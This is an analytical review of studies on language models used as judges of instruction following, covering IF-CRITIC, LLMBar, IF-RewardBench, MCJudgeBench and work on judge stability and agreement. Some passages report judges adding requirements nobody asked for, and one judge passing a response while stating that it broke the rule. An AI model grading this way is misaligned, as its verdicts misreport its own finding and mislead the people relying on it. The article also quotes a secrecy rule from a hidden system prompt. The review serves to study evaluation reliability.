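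Much of that gap may come from how the two teams measured success. The measure used by He and colleagues counts a sensible criterion as an error if the expert didn't include it. Inspecting a finished checklist is more lenient, because a reader can easily approve five plausible questions without noticing that a sixth is missing. The TRUEBench results suggest this is a real danger. I would trust a generated checklist to contain mostly valid questions, but not to be complete.

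### Training a dedicated checker

General-purpose judges tend to miss violations. When Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on whole checklists, its F1 was at least 0.849 for constraints that responses met, but between 0.278 and 0.548 for constraints they violated. The researchers built IF-CRITIC, a model with 14 billion parameters, specifically to check constraints better. It reads a request, a response and a checklist, and produces an explanation and a verdict for every item in one pass.

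The training data started with 55,000 requests and two responses to each. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, graded each response five times. The team then filtered its work in four stages:

1. Two other models checked whether each explanation was correct and matched its verdict. The team discarded the 11.3% that failed.
2. For length constraints, a model extracted the relevant part of the response and a program measured it. DeepSeek-R1 then revised its grading using the result.
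3. The majority verdict won, but only if at least 75% of the remaining gradings agreed with it.
4. Among the explanations that supported the winning verdict, the team kept the one most similar to the others.

People checked 353 of the resulting verdicts and found 96.03% correct.

The team first trained IF-CRITIC to imitate these gradings. On a separate part of the data, they then had it grade each response ten times and looked for attempts with at least one wrong verdict. They made a corrected copy of such an attempt by replacing only the faulty parts with explanations from other attempts that had reached the right verdict, then trained the model to prefer the corrected copy. The two versions differ only where the model went wrong, so the training concentrates on those mistakes.

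IF-CRITIC's average F1 across four test sets was 0.866, compared with 0.857 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.849 for o4-mini. That is impressive for such a small model, but the lead is narrow and uneven. Gemini 3 Pro did better on the CFBench requests, and both Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini did better on Multi-IF, where code determines the correct verdicts. IF-CRITIC's lead was clearest on a test set whose checklists came from its own generator. Like the general-purpose judges, it was worse at recognising violations than successes, and its F1 for violations ranged from 0.739 to 0.844.

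The most useful lesson may be that even a model trained specifically to grade constraints benefits from a program that counts. When the team left out the second stage of filtering, the F1 on Multi-IF fell from 0.895 to 0.825, more than when they left out any other single stage.

### Code for counts, a judge for meaning

Hybrid grading applies that lesson by using code to check what it can and a judge for the rest. Many constraints need both. To check whether the summary of the hotel reviews has two sentences, a grader must first find the summary, which is hard for a fixed rule, and then count its sentences, which is hard for a model. ComplexBench's grader therefore extracts the relevant part of the response for each question, then passes that part to a rule or a judge.

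Zhao and colleagues measured what this division achieves. They compared three ways of grading with the verdicts of three expert annotators on 1,000 constraints. In the first, a model graded its own output. In the second, a different model graded everything. The third, which they call "decoupled", used code where possible and a different model for the rest. The kappa values were:

| Type of constraint | Model grades itself | Separate judge | Decoupled |
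|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Formatting | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Keywords | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Meaning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Logic and relations | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Judges working alone did worst on length, with false-pass rates of 21.3% when models graded themselves and 18.6% with a separate judge. They did much better on keywords. A developer who has time to write only one code checker should probably write a word counter.

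Removing self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own writing, explains little of the improvement on meaning from 0.72 to 0.85, although Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to it. A separate judge also removes self-preference, and it reached only 0.74. Most of the gain must come from something else in the decoupled set-up, such as the judge's prompt or the choice of model, which the experiment doesn't isolate. The gain isn't evidence that moving the counting to code makes a judge better at assessing meaning.

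The perfect agreement on length is also somewhat suspect. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a request to explain photosynthesis in exactly 100 words. They present one answer as exactly 100 words, but it has 79, even if every plus sign and arrow counts as a word. They reject the other for exceeding the limit, but it has 97. Whoever marked these examples evidently didn't use a word counter. The general finding that judges count badly is still credible, because the IF-CRITIC study and several others support it.

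*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, was developed at the bank Capital One and has 4,000 prompts. Each combines a writing task, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, with one of eight products and between 1 and 20 constraints from a list of 21. The order of the constraints varies, to measure whether models neglect those at the beginning or the end. Code checks most of the formatting, vocabulary and sentence-length rules. GPT-4o-mini grades constraints on meaning and business or legal requirements, one at a time. For one of these, it checks the product features in the response against the product description. A checklist can therefore catch some invented details if its author includes a suitable item.

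MOSAIC is much more lenient than InFoBench, where even a minor deviation fails the question. MOSAIC's graders give partial scores, and a score of 0.5 or higher becomes a pass. For the rule that no sentence should exceed 25 words, the partial score is the share of sentences within the limit. A response can break the rule in half its sentences and still pass, which helps explain why all seven models scored above 99% on it. The judge uses a scale of 0 to 10 on which 5 means "neutral", so a neutral verdict apparently counts as a pass too.

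To check the judge, two experts gave their own verdicts on 250 responses. The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. Purpura and colleagues consider this highly reliable, but they don't name the measure. The result is very good if the measure is kappa, but much less reassuring if it is the plain share of matching verdicts, because the judge then disagreed with each expert on 17% or 18% of verdicts. Averaged over the eight constraints on meaning and business or legal requirements, the judge passed between 93% and 96% of each model's responses. If the sample was similar, the judge failed at most 7% of it, so at least 10 percentage points of the disagreement would have to come from responses that the judge passed and the expert failed.

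## Comparisons of judge verdicts with human labels

Several research teams have built datasets solely to test judges. People label a set of responses, a judge grades the same responses, and the researchers count how often the judge's grades match the human labels. The results depend heavily on which responses the researchers pick and how well people agree with one another.

### Polished answers to the wrong request

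Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It contains 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, only one response follows the instruction, and the judge has to pick it.

Of these pairs, 319 are adversarial: the response that ignores the instruction tends to look better. To make the largest group, the researchers had a weak model answer one instruction and paired the result with a better writer's answer to a similar instruction. If the first instruction asks for a poem about autumn and the second asks for a story about autumn, a judge that sees only the first should choose the clumsy poem over the polished story. The researchers also tested judges based on ChatGPT, discarded the pairs that these judges mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand.

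With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 73.1% of the adversarial pairs. It reached 80.8% when the prompt added general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, and 82.8% with the best prompt. Asking for reasoning as well as giving the rules lowered the score to 76.6%, because GPT-4 often focused on the responses' polish when it reasoned. This no longer seems to be a problem, since GLM-4.6, a 2025 model, became much worse at ranking responses when Wen and colleagues switched off its reasoning.

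Two members of Zeng's team who hadn't worked on the LLMBar pairs agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 95%. In tests that Wen and colleagues published in 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1%. With only 60 pairs in the human sample, the true human agreement rate could be as low as 86%, so LLMBar no longer clearly shows that the best judges are worse than people.

### Choosing between near misses

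In practice, a developer is more likely to need a judge to compare eight decent poems from the same model, one of which has a line too many, than to choose between a poem and a story. IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, is much closer to the first case.

Its 842 instructions include 393 single requests, 202 at the end of a conversation, and 247 with a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Each instruction contains 5.4 constraints on average. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote all eight responses, so they differ less in style than responses from different models would. The final set has 6,011 responses.

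Two annotators labelled each response on each constraint, except those the source benchmark already had a program to check. An inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the labels they agreed on.

The researchers then had to decide which responses were better. They could have counted the constraints that each response met, but this would have treated all constraints as equally important. Under their rule, one response beats another only if it is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose a swimming club asks for a text message about a cancelled session, and a model writes four versions:

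| Response | Under 30 words | Gives the new date | Apologises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No |

Response A beats the other three, and B beats D. B meets twice as many constraints as C but doesn't beat it, because C apologises and B doesn't. C and D aren't ranked against each other either, so only four of the six pairs have a preferred response. Annotators then checked every such preference and removed doubtful ones, for example where the losing response was better written. They kept 71.2% of the preferences, which left 9,145.

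To test a judge, the researchers have it grade every constraint and rank the responses by the share they meet. They compare this ranking with the human preferences using Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A single mistake can lower the correlation a lot. If a judge fails to detect the missing apology in B, it still gets 11 of the 12 verdicts right, but A and B now tie, so its ranking no longer reproduces one of the four human preferences.

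These are some of the results:

| Grader | F1, met constraints | F1, violated constraints | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.609 would mean that Gemini 3 Pro put about 80% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 88% for people. The human score comes from a small team, a new group that followed the original procedure, including the inspector and the discussion of disagreements. One person working alone would probably do worse.

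The high F1 scores on met constraints are less informative than the scores on violated constraints, because 74.6% of the constraints are met and a program that always printed "met" would get roughly 0.85. Pooling all the constraints gives a rough estimate of the underlying error rates. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 40% of the violations, while people missed about a third. Both wrongly flagged about 5% of the met constraints, so almost all of Gemini's disadvantage comes from marking violated constraints as met.

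Judges had the most trouble, and fell furthest behind people, on style constraints and on what Wen and colleagues call "situation" constraints, which ask the model to play a role or write from within a scenario. One example asks it to be an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease whose memories are confused and fragmentary. Judges did better on format and numerical constraints, even though they are poor at counting words. This may be because the numerical category also includes easy counts such as "provide two different solutions". Constraints that depended on a condition or an earlier step were harder for judges than simple ones.

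Grading also became harder as the responses got better. Strong models make fewer violations, and their eight responses are more similar to one another. A judge that was good enough for last year's models may therefore be inadequate now.

Using a bad judge can do less harm in practice than the correlations suggest. For 300 new instructions, each judge picked the best of eight responses. Gemini 3 Flash's picks met 85.1% of their constraints, while those of Qwen2.5-7B, whose rank correlation was only 0.094, met 80.7%. The 4.4-point gain is worth having, but the eight responses were probably too similar for a bad choice to matter much.

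### What a checklist settles in advance

Wen and colleagues also tried judging without a checklist. The judge compared two responses at a time, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Most judges did worse this way, but the averages conceal a pattern. Each cell in this table gives the rank correlation with a checklist, followed by the one without:

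| Judge | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |

The checklist helped all four judges with conversations and system prompts, but for single requests it helped only GLM-4.6. This pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that judges struggle to find the constraints in a complex instruction. In a long conversation, some early instructions still apply and others have lapsed, and whoever wrote the checklist has already worked out which.

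The checklist also settles conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request. In one example, the system prompt requires three bullets marked with asterisks and at least two words in capitals, while the user asks for five bullets marked with hyphens and no capitals. The benchmark gives the system prompt priority, so the checklist contains only the system prompt's constraints. Without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both preferred the response that followed the user's instructions.

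Fifty of the 247 instructions with system prompts come from a benchmark full of conflicting instructions. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a correlation of −0.474 with the annotators' labels, so it mostly chose the response they had rejected. If all instructions count equally, leaving out these 50 would raise its correlation without a checklist from 0.208 to about 0.38, close to the 0.415 it got with one. Much of its apparent weakness with system prompts therefore comes from disagreeing with the annotators about whose instructions take priority, and a sentence in the judge's prompt might fix that.

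Reward models, which are trained to score or compare responses, usually so that another model can learn from the results, did worst. None of the eight tested scored above 0.133. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 88.1% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, level with DeepSeek-V3.2. It evidently detects when a response answers the wrong question, but not when one of several similar responses misses a constraint. High scores on LLMBar are therefore poor evidence that a judge can grade responses to multi-constraint requests.

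### Deliberate violations and accidental ones

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found the opposite weakness in their judges. SEQUOR measures whether models keep to constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" over 50-turn conversations. To choose a judge, the researchers paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. They had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 write one answer that satisfied each constraint and one that violated it, then checked a sample to confirm that the answers did so.

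All four candidate judges recognised at least 98% of the violations, but only 85% to 91% of the answers that were meant to satisfy the constraint. GPT-oss-120B, which the team chose partly for its efficiency, got 98.8% and 88.3%.

Part of the contrast with IF-RewardBench comes from the choice of measure. If GPT-oss-120B made errors at the same rates on a set in which 74.6% of constraints are met, its F1 would be about 0.94 for met constraints and 0.85 for violated ones. It would appear worse at judging violations despite catching nearly all of them, because even a low rate of false fails produces many false alarms when most constraints are met.

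A real difference remains, because Gemini 3 Pro's F1 on violations was only 0.681. The most likely reason is that a model told to break a rule breaks it blatantly. If the rule is to avoid pronouns, a deliberate violation will be full of them, whereas a model trying to comply might miss a single "it". The test therefore shows that judges catch obvious violations but provides little evidence about how they handle subtle ones.

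Some of the false fails may also be correct verdicts, because the label "satisfied" records what GPT-5.2 was trying to do, and researchers inspected only some of the answers. If GPT-5.2 tried to avoid pronouns and missed one, a judge that noticed would be marked wrong. The test was also easier for the judges because the researchers had already discarded constraints on which three judge models often disagreed, and those same three models were among the four candidates.

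### Requirements overlooked and requirements added

Judges face a harder task when the response is a long report or the record of an agent's work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) tests judges on both, using 2,458 criteria with human labels. Of these, 1,615 apply to research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and 843 apply to records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400.

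Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest success rate on research reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding (89.4%), averaged over met and violated criteria. People averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best judges were about as good as people. The coding scores are less precise because only 145 of the coding criteria were violated and the researchers split them among four categories that count equally.

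Peng and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as sufficient. One criterion required a table row about a study to include its title, its F-test and its findings on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In another case, a hidden system prompt told a coding assistant never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. The assistant refused to reveal a key but explained that a rule forbade it. The judge passed the response for protecting the key, although the criterion was about keeping the system prompt private.

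The second kind of mistake is adding a requirement. One answer described a GitHub filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. The annotators considered the criterion met, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. Judges can also replace one requirement with another. One criterion required the assistant to write in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because the user had written in English. Replying in the user's language is sensible in general, but it didn't meet this criterion.

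The same model can be strict when judging one type of work and lenient when judging another. GPT-5.4 tended to turn optional steps into requirements when it graded coding, but it accepted near matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient about coding and strict about facts and formatting in reports. Developers shouldn't assume that the leniency they measure on one type of work carries over to another.

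Grading the whole checklist at once, which the IF-CRITIC study found mostly harmless, also becomes risky when inputs are long. On a fifth of the data, Peng and colleagues compared grading one criterion at a time with grading in batches. Batching made little consistent difference for research reports, but for coding, every judge they tested got worse with batches of four or five criteria, often by more than 20 points.

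### How firm the human standard is

IF-RewardBench reports kappas of 0.67 and 0.87 for its annotators, but the two aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The first is for two people working independently, who agreed on 92% of verdicts. The second compares annotators with the project's final labels, which they matched 95% of the time. These annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, which tends to raise agreement. The mix of verdicts also changed. The reported figures imply that about 86% of constraints were met in the first round but only about 74% in the second, probably because the researchers had dropped responses that weren't part of any preference. With the first round's mix, 95% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.79.

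The scores from the fresh team of people show better how reproducible the labels are. Their F1 scores correspond to a kappa of about 0.67 with the final labels, the same as in the first round. The same rough calculation gives a kappa of about 0.59 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge. It is fairly close to the human level, but mainly because people disagree with one another so often.

The gap between people and the judge is wider in *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams. Two reviewers and a judge, the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, applied 200 yes-or-no criteria to exam answers from five models. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the criteria (kappa 0.82). The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64).

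Disagreement between the reviewers can't explain most of the judge's errors. The two reviewers differed on 11 criteria, and on each of these the judge had to contradict one of them. That accounts for 11 of the judge's 47 disagreements with the reviewers (21 with one and 26 with the other). The other 36 must come from 18 criteria, 9% of the total, on which the judge contradicted both.

Most of the judge's errors were false passes, which Santos and colleagues consider the better bias for a benchmark that ranks models. But the ranking is reliable only if the judge is equally lenient with every model, and even then leniency shrinks the differences between their scores. The judge, Sabiá-4, also wrote the criteria and was one of the models ranked. The reviewers saw no sign that it favoured any family of models, but answers from five models are too few to rule out favouritism.

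The human scores in the study of research and coding tasks should also be read with caution, because the method overstates how accurate people are. A hired group and an internal group labelled everything separately and agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers rechecked only the disagreements to produce the final labels, then scored both groups against them, so any mistake the two groups shared counted as correct. On coding, the hired group scored 94.8%, GPT-5.4 89.4% and the internal group 86.2%.

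There is some evidence that the human labels are mostly sound. If many of them were wrong, good judges should contradict the same ones. But the apparent mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research and 21% on coding, so most were probably errors by individual judges.

### When the labels themselves are in dispute

Judges and human raters sometimes disagree about what a request means. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, 2026) studied ways of making a model write about a chosen topic. They gave models generic prompts such as "Tell a story", then scored 1,200 of the responses from 0 to 2 for how well each followed its prompt. A judge, OLMo2-32B, scored the same texts. Its kappa with the researchers was 0.46 for instruction following, compared with 0.62 for fluency.

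In more than half of the one-point disagreements (176 cases), the researchers gave a 1, for a weak relation to the prompt, and the judge gave a 2, for a strong one. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the model began by defining the word, "A belief is a deep, personal conviction or opinion". The researchers evidently wanted the model to choose a belief and explain it, but the judge accepted an explanation of what a belief is.

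The human reading seems more natural, but the other one isn't absurd. The researchers agreed well with one another on a shared set of 30 texts, which shows that they read the prompts the same way, but not that the people who write such prompts would read them that way. Calling these 176 verdicts false passes means accepting the researchers' interpretation, which more labels from the same group wouldn't test.

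Errors in the labels also limit how good a judge can appear. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the judge's own errors are unrelated to them. A perfect judge will agree with the labels 90% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time will agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time will agree on 82%. The label errors make all of these judges look worse and narrow the differences between them. If a judge makes the same mistakes as the labellers, those mistakes count as agreement and make it look better instead.

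Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used models to produce most of the labels in *RubricEval*. Four judge models graded criteria from existing benchmarks, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed at first. If the four agreed on a second look, the criterion went into an easy set. If they didn't, two stronger models read the judges' arguments, and the criterion went into a hard set if those two agreed.

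People agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160 criteria from the easy and hard sets. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8% on the hard set, so it could hardly have done better, and it was one of the two models that had decided those labels. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Their scores are more informative because label errors of this size can't explain them.

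Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which the two stronger models disagreed. The other teams also removed unclear cases. Wen and colleagues kept only preferences that two annotators both considered correct and unambiguous, Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and Canaverde and colleagues dropped constraints on which their judges disagreed. Removing these cases is reasonable, since a test needs right answers, but it means the published agreement figures apply to relatively clear requests rather than the unfiltered ones that users send.

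The choice of judge can greatly change a model's score. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same Qwen2.5-7B responses to requests from CFBench. The responses met 55% of the constraints according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. When the judges took one constraint at a time and explained their reasoning first, the range narrowed to 62–74%, so about half the gap came from careless grading. The other 12 points could be further mistakes or differences in interpretation, and labels that leave out the disputed cases can't be used to distinguish them.

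## Repeated and reworded gradings of the same response

A comparison with human labels normally uses one verdict per constraint. If a judge passes a constraint that people failed, the comparison can't show whether the judge would make the same mistake every time. To find out, researchers have the judge grade the response again. They can repeat the grading exactly, reorder the checklist, or paraphrase the response without affecting any constraint. The right verdict stays the same, so even without human labels, researchers know that a judge whose verdict changes must have been wrong at least once.

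Grading the same response repeatedly can't detect mistakes that a judge makes every time. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests judges by rewording their instructions, gives a perfect stability score to a judge that is wrong about every item, provided it is wrong in the same way under both wordings. This is deliberate, since the paper treats correctness as a separate question.

### How often verdicts change

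MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues' test of judges, measures both. Its 141 instructions come from InFoBench and ComplexBench and contain 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one response to each instruction, because a stronger model would have met nearly every constraint. Annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". Three of them labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88.

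The judges graded these responses in three ways:

- five times with an identical prompt, at temperature 1, a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's output
- with three altered prompts, which reordered the constraints, changed their formatting, or moved the sections of the prompt around
- with reworded responses, which either paraphrased a few phrases or rearranged the content

For the second and third tests, the researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. A model wrote 282 reworded responses, and annotators kept the 201 that left every label unchanged. Most of the others failed because the response was too tightly constrained to reword, such as a floor plan drawn in text characters. The rewording results therefore provide little evidence about strict formats.

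The inconsistency rate for repeated runs is the share of constraints on which the five verdicts aren't all the same. Suppose a library asks for a notice about its new opening hours, and a judge grades the result five times:

| Constraint | Five verdicts | Any change? | Pairs of runs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one paragraph | 5 yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| Gives the Sunday hours | 4 yes, 1 partial | Yes | 4 of 10 |
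| Thanks the volunteers | 5 yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| Sounds friendly | 3 yes, 2 partial | Yes | 6 of 10 |

The verdict changed on two of the four constraints, so the inconsistency rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues also give a pairwise version, the chance that two runs differ on a constraint, which here is 10 out of 40 pairs, or 25%. For altered prompts and reworded responses, the rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the original verdict.

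These are the results. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without reasoning and the second is with it:

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Any change in five runs | Two runs differ | Altered prompt | Reworded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 → 0.616 | 9.5% → 14.7% | 4.5% → 7.4% | 9.0% → 8.6% | 7.5% → 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 → 0.637 | 5.7% → 5.2% | 2.6% → 2.5% | 6.4% → 6.2% | 5.0% → 4.0% |
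| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 → 0.603 | 2.9% → 14.1% | 1.6% → 7.4% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.5% → 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 → 0.569 | 7.4% → 14.8% | 3.6% → 7.7% | 5.6% → 6.7% | 3.8% → 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 0.598 | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.529 | 24.2% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.441 | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges run with and without it, but it made two of them less stable on every test. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1% with it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more stable on every test. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how judges decide borderline cases, which could correct some verdicts and make others less stable.

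They also observe that judges are generally less sensitive to a reworded response than to a second run. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a verdict has several chances to change over five runs but only one when the response is reworded. Going by the pairwise rates, rewording the response and altering the prompt each changed more verdicts than a second run did in 6 of the 11 configurations. Even this may understate the effect of wording, since the repeated runs had the higher temperature. But models can vary a little even at temperature 0, so wording may not have caused every change in the last two columns.

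Altered prompts usually turned right verdicts wrong about as often as they turned wrong verdicts right, so the changes mostly cancel out in an average. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was an exception, with 64% of such changes making a right verdict wrong. A model's constraint-level score should therefore be fairly stable, but the grade of a single response is less stable. If two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro differ on 3.3% of constraints, and the differences are independent, at least one verdict will differ in about 29% of ten-constraint requests. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one changed verdict can turn a pass into a fail.

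For most judges, individual verdicts varied most across repeated runs when the instruction had two constraints, and varied less when it had more. Lee and colleagues suspect that a long checklist divides the request into clearer questions, but they didn't test this. The data on short requests are also limited, since the 48 instructions in the benchmark's easy set contain only 131 constraints in total. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, and Wen and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as the number of constraints rose.

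Stability also varied with the type of constraint. For several commercial judges, gradings of faithfulness to a source were among the least stable when the prompt or response changed.

Other studies report much more consistent judges. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. The developers attribute the agreement they found between different judges to rubric items that each test one thing and can be understood on their own. Such items probably help a single judge stay consistent too. MCJudgeBench also has a third label, which gives a judge more ways to change its verdict.

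### What repetition can't fix

If verdicts vary at random, a developer can grade each response several times and use the majority verdict, though this can require many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges chose between pairs of responses, and it took an average of 11 runs for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50. It also makes sense to vary the prompt between runs, because some of the prompt's effects are systematic and repeating the same prompt won't average them out. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored stories and summaries on several criteria at once, and a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests.

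But the majority verdict from 50 runs is only the one the judge gives most often, and it can still be wrong. Suppose the library's notice gives the Sunday opening time but not the closing time. A person would label that constraint "partial". The judge in the example said "yes" four times out of five, so more runs would only make the wrong verdict more certain. Most judges in MCJudgeBench made this kind of mistake, marking "partial" cases "yes" more often than "partial".

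The program that always prints "yes" would have an inconsistency rate of zero, lower than any judge's, and its accuracy came within a percentage point of the most accurate judge's. It falls far behind the best judge only on macro-F1, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.637.

The judges may still be useful even though their accuracy is close to the program's. The program never finds a violation, while a judge that finds some will also fail a few constraints that the response met. When 85% of constraints are met, those false fails can lower the judge's accuracy as much as the violations it finds raise it. If the responses had met only half their constraints, the program's accuracy would have been 50%, and a competent judge would have scored much higher. Accuracy of 85% on responses like these is therefore no evidence that a judge can find violations.

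The judge with a macro-F1 of 0.637 was right more often than that figure suggests, with an accuracy of 0.828. Macro-F1 gives a third of its weight to the 33 "partial" cases, which make up 5% of the labels and are the ones judges handle worst. It also penalises a judge for answering "no" when the label is "partial", although both would count as a fail on a yes-or-no checklist.

A judge can also repeat the same verdict while giving different evidence for it. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four older models check AI-written performance reviews and career statements, up to 90 times each, at temperature 0. Their yes-or-no verdicts matched more than 99% of the time, but when they checked a word limit, they kept citing different word counts to justify the same verdict. The most common count appeared in only 19% of runs for the reviews and 30% for the career statements. The study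 measured only stability, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong, and a judge can miscount and still be right if the text is far below the limit. But a judge that can't reproduce its count shouldn't be trusted when the text is near the limit.

One way to test whether a judge is using the criterion is to make a change that should alter the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and responses the same but reversed the meaning of each criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Verdicts reversed in 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. Faulty criteria are unlikely to explain most of such a large shortfall. These judges would appear stable in a test that made only harmless changes.

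A model's scores can be very stable but still inaccurate when compared with human labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small models graded 300 responses, giving each a score out of 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.275). The people agreed very closely with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlation.

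Some researchers have tried to assess a judge without labels or repeated runs by using reliability statistics from educational testing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated one of these, KR-20, for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on science answers and for the correct verdicts, which Zhu knew from having constructed the answers. Both came to 0.52, although the judge had accepted 10.4% of the points missing from the answers. The statistic mainly measured how much the answers varied.

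### When judges agree with one another

Asking several judges seems safer than asking one judge several times, and when the judges agree, many teams take it as a sign that the verdict is right. When they disagree, the obvious remedy is a clearer rubric.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested that remedy with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using the disputed cases and the judges' explanations but no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the results were:

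| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Alpha is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders. The judges clearly agreed more with one another when the disputed clauses were rewritten, but not detectably more with the experts. Their agreement with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.494, which could easily be chance, and so could the apparent advantage of the random rewrites. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed reliably. The medical part was a weak test because only 5 of its 34 criteria had been rewritten.

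Han and Kim's explanation is convincing. If a rubric asks for a "brief" apology, some judges may accept two sentences while others insist on one. If an editor changes "brief" to "one sentence", the judges will agree, but they will agree on the wrong rule if the people who labelled the responses would have accepted two. Disagreement among judges shows where a rubric is ambiguous, but someone still has to ask people what they meant.

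Judges can also reach the same wrong verdict on a clause that is clear but awkwardly phrased. One of the medical criteria passes a response only if it doesn't ask follow-up questions. In a preliminary test, both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna passed a response that consisted only of follow-up questions. Haiku explained that the response broke the rule but still returned the value for a pass.

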